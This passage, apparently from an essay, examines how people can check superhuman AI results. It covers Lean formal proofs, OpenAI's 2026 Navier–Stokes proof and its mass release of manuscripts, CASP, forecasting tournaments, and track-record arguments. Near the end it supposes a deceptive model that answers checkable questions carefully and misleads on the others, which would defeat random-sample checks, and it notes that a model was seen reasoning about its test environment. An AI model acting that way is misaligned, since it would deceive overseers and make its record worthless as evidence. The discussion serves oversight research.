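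This reply is persuasive about incentives, but the SEC's failure to adopt its plan for assigning rating agencies suggests that politics could block a similar plan for AI. AI companies would probably oppose such a plan, and a law that created licences without it could lead to the arrangement the critics fear.

Assigning auditors fairly also would not tell a regulator which ones are competent. Investors eventually learned from defaults that the credit ratings had been wrong, but an auditor who approves a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster will look right 99% of the time, so a clean record is weak evidence of skill. The regulator could instead test applicants on models with planted flaws, though the subtlest flaws are hard to plant.

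## Superhuman AI results that can be checked without a superior judge

The difficulty of planting subtle flaws matters less for some questions, because people can check an answer that they could never have found.

Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 can divide it by each prime number in turn and will succeed on the 23rd try, with 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes only one multiplication. The difference in effort between finding and checking grows as the numbers get larger. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored a 250-digit number in a calculation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years, but a laptop can multiply the two factors in an instant. The check works equally well whether the factors came from a mathematician, an AI system or a lucky guess.

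Many claims have no such short check. A programmer can show that a program has a fault by finding an input that crashes it, which anyone can then test, but no single run can show that the program has no faults. Similarly, an evaluator can show that an AI model can break into a network, but not that it never would. Claims that a model is dangerous are therefore often easier to check than claims that it is safe.

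In mathematics, a short proof can establish that something never happens, and a computer can check the proof.

### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments written in its own formal language. A proof goes through these steps:

1. A mathematician or an AI model writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and a proof in Lean's language.
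2. Lean's automated tools fill in routine steps and produce a fully detailed version.
3. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, accepts that version only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules.

Only the kernel has to be reliable. If an AI model invents a step or one of the automated tools has a bug, the detailed proof will contain an invalid step, and the kernel will reject it. The kernel is short enough for a few programmers to read in full, which nobody could do with the reasoning of a large AI model.

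The kernel itself could have a bug, so other people have written independent kernels, often in other programming languages. A false proof would pass all of them only if each had a flaw that let it through, which is unlikely unless the programmers all misunderstood the logic in the same way. The Lean Kernel Arena, which went live in 2026 according to Lean's website, tests such checkers publicly.

An author can also bypass the kernel openly, because Lean allows people to leave a step unproved or add an axiom, a statement the kernel accepts without proof. Someone who added the theorem itself as an axiom could prove it in one line. Readers can have Lean list every axiom and unproved step that a proof depends on. The ten AI proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026 used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, and OpenAI included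 files for rechecking them with a separate program.

Formal proofs used to be rare because writing them was extremely tedious (Cook 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). AI models can now do much of this work.

### The link that people still have to check

Lean can confirm that a formal statement is true, but people still have to make sure it is the statement they wanted to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes. For example, when Lean works with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, subtraction never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who copies an ordinary formula without knowing this may prove a different theorem from the one they intended.

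Contradictory conditions cause worse problems. If a theorem covers every fluid that meets ten conditions, and two of those conditions contradict each other, no fluid meets them all. The theorem is then true and the kernel would accept its proof, but mathematicians would learn nothing from it.

Checking the statements of OpenAI's August results instead of the proofs would reduce a mathematician's reading from 249 pages to twelve statements, though they would also have to understand the definitions behind each statement. When the results were released, AI agents had reviewed the work but no outside mathematician had.

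### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that this can happen, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean.

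The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* reports that the institute's test is much slower, because a solution must be published, wait at least two years and be generally accepted by mathematicians.

Lean did not check the written paper that OpenAI released along with the Lean proof, though readers could easily assume it had. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the paper and the proof differ. In one place, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result has, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the paper's claim there is stronger than the one Lean verified.

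Bastounis and colleagues show how this can happen with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 when the correct value is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to put the argument into Lean, it used the right factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and produced a valid proof. Lean therefore verified the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

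Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the flow can break down can rely on the Lean version, but a mathematician who wants to use a step from the paper still has to check that step.

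A proof can also be right without teaching anyone much. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured one possible reason using other formal proofs by OpenAI's models. Intermediate claims made 40% of these proofs longer, compared with 13% of the proofs in Lean's main library. Useless steps don't stop the kernel from accepting a proof, but a human reader has to work out which steps are useful.

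### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported formal proofs for many of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share at 42% and added that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Lean would have rejected the false step. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts.

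By late November, the evidence for the best-known results varied widely. *FT* (2026), 72news.ru's summary of a Financial Times article, covers the second result in the table.

| Result | State of the evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | Lean proof of a nine-line statement, which an outsider also checked | Leech and colleagues |
| A special case of the Hodge conjecture | Not yet verified, though it had simplified one number theorist's work | 72news.ru |
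| No algorithm can decide whether every polynomial equation has a solution in fractions | Depended on two other results from the release that nobody had confirmed by 10 October | Leech and colleagues |
| The Yang–Mills theory of physics is mathematically sound (announced on 26 October) | OpenAI had withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it | Hindustan Times |

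The zeta function result has the best support. Its formal statement is short and uses a standard definition from Lean's main library, so a mistranslation is unlikely. The full Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge's computer-checked proof established in November, also implies it. The result about equations is less certain because its proof depends on its own argument and two other results. If each of the three has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole proof has an 86% chance.

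Mathematicians had examined only a small part of the release. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts related to his specialty and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or fixable but some to contain serious errors (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

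Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. The company had tried about 4,000, and a small error rate over that many attempts can produce many false results. If a model finds real proofs for 340 of 4,000 problems and writes convincing false proofs for 1% of the other 3,660, about 37 of its 377 results, or 10%, will be false. If it had tried only 400 problems and solved the same 340, it would probably have produced at most one false result. OpenAI at least disclosed the number of attempts this time, which it had not done for its August proofs, as Willison (2026) noted.

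Asking another AI model to check a result is a poor substitute for a formal proof. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check one of the main results from OpenAI's 722 mathematical papers, and it called the result a serious hallucination. The model might have found a real error or failed to follow a correct argument, and a reader can't tell which from its verdict alone. Lean's kernel is a far simpler program than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it checks formal proofs more reliably because it doesn't have to judge whether an argument sounds plausible.

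### Games, proteins and forecasts

Outside mathematics, people can sometimes judge a superhuman system by its results. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a professional commentator thought was a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and the match, 4–1, and people could see that it had won without understanding the move.

Games can quickly show which player is stronger. A match between a person and a program takes days, and two programs can play thousands of fast games in a day. Detecting a small difference in strength takes many games, however. A program that is 20 Elo points stronger than another should win about 53% of their games. If there are no draws, it takes about 1,200 games to reliably distinguish that score from an even match. The results measure overall strength rather than the quality of each move, since a strong program can win despite a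 bad move.

Researchers can check an AI's predictions of protein shapes against laboratory experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take years. Since 1994, researchers have run a contest called CASP every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have found, or soon expect to find, but have not published. Teams predict the shapes from the amino acids, and assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to an experimental result.

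CASP takes most of a year to produce results, but entrants can't look up the answers and assessors don't have to be better at prediction than the entrants. Experiments also contain errors, so they become a less useful standard once predictions are about as accurate as the experiments.

Forecasting tournaments score predictions against what happens. In the Metaculus Cup, which continued in 2026, people and AI systems give probabilities for events over about four months. An AI system from Mantic, a British start-up, came eighth among several hundred participants in the summer of 2025.

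One round has too few questions to rank good forecasters reliably. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. If the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, the better forecaster will lead after 60 questions only about three times in four. Establishing the difference with reasonable confidence would take more than 300 independent questions. Forecasts about the next 20 years take 20 years to check, so there is no comparable record for the long-term questions about AI that divide experts.

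### Research with no agreed result

Much research has no theorem, game or event that settles whether it is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but Kirgis's team had to ask the researchers who wrote those papers to judge the results, and they rejected both.

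The authors knew the questions better than almost anyone, although they may have favoured their own approach. Two cases are too few to show how often AI research of this kind fails. Even in a larger study, if the system surpassed the authors, their rejection of its work could mean either that the work was poor or that they had not understood it.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

A system that keeps being right when people can check might also be right when they can't. The argument has three steps:

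1. The system has been right in nearly every case that people have checked.
2. The unchecked cases call for the same ability.
3. The system is therefore probably right in the unchecked cases too.

A system's record on checked cases is evidence of its accuracy on unchecked ones if the checked cases are a random sample. If a system has been right in all of 300 randomly chosen cases, its error rate is probably below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. But people usually check the cases that are easiest to check, not a random sample.

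AlphaFold is the strongest example of the argument. DeepMind has published more than 200 million predicted structures, about a thousand times as many as experimenters had determined. The task is the same for every protein, and AlphaFold estimates its confidence in each part of a structure, so researchers can compare those estimates with experiments. But experimenters most often determine the structures of rigid proteins, so a good CASP score is weaker evidence about proteins with flexible parts. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, found that some parts predicted with very high confidence did not match experimental data.

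The second step is harder to defend when the tasks differ. It resembles referred expertise, in which a manager from one field of physics runs a project in another. But an AI system that excels at mathematics may have no experience relevant to economic policy, and if it surpasses the specialists there, they can't easily correct it. Investors made this mistake before 2008, when they trusted the rating agencies on mortgage securities because of the agencies' record with companies.

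Even within one task, a system that succeeds in some situations can fail in others. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into unusual positions, although it was otherwise a weak player. A strong amateur learned the strategy and also beat superhuman programs. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was accurate, but those games had not tested it in such positions.

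The way models are trained is another reason to doubt the second step. Developers train them heavily on mathematics and programming because a computer can reward right answers automatically. When a computer can't check the answers, developers often rely on people's ratings, which Wen and colleagues found can reward answers that merely sound right. Easy checking therefore helps explain why models are so good at mathematics, but the questions to which people want to extend that record lack it.

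The formal proofs in OpenAI's October release also don't show how often the model is right. If the formal statements are accurate, a false result could not have received a valid formal proof, so every result with one was certain to be true. Counting how many of the results that had no formal proof in October turn out to be true would be more informative, although the results that people settle first might be the easiest ones.

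A model might also behave differently when it expects its answers to be checked. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and a capable model could probably also guess which questions people can settle. A deceptive model could answer those questions carefully and mislead people on the others. Its record would then be perfect but would reveal nothing about its answers to the questions people most need help with. There is no direct evidence that current models do this, but a good record can't rule it out.

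People can reduce this risk by checking a random sample of the model's answers, chosen after it has given them. Suppose a company asks a model for 10,000 engineering designs and spends heavily on testing 100 of them. If 5% of the designs have hidden faults that the tests would reveal, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one fault will turn up. The model can't prepare for the test because the company picks which designs to examine only after the model has produced them all. This method can build a track record on answers that are expensive to check, but not on questions that nobody can settle however much they spend, such as whether a policy was the fairest one available.
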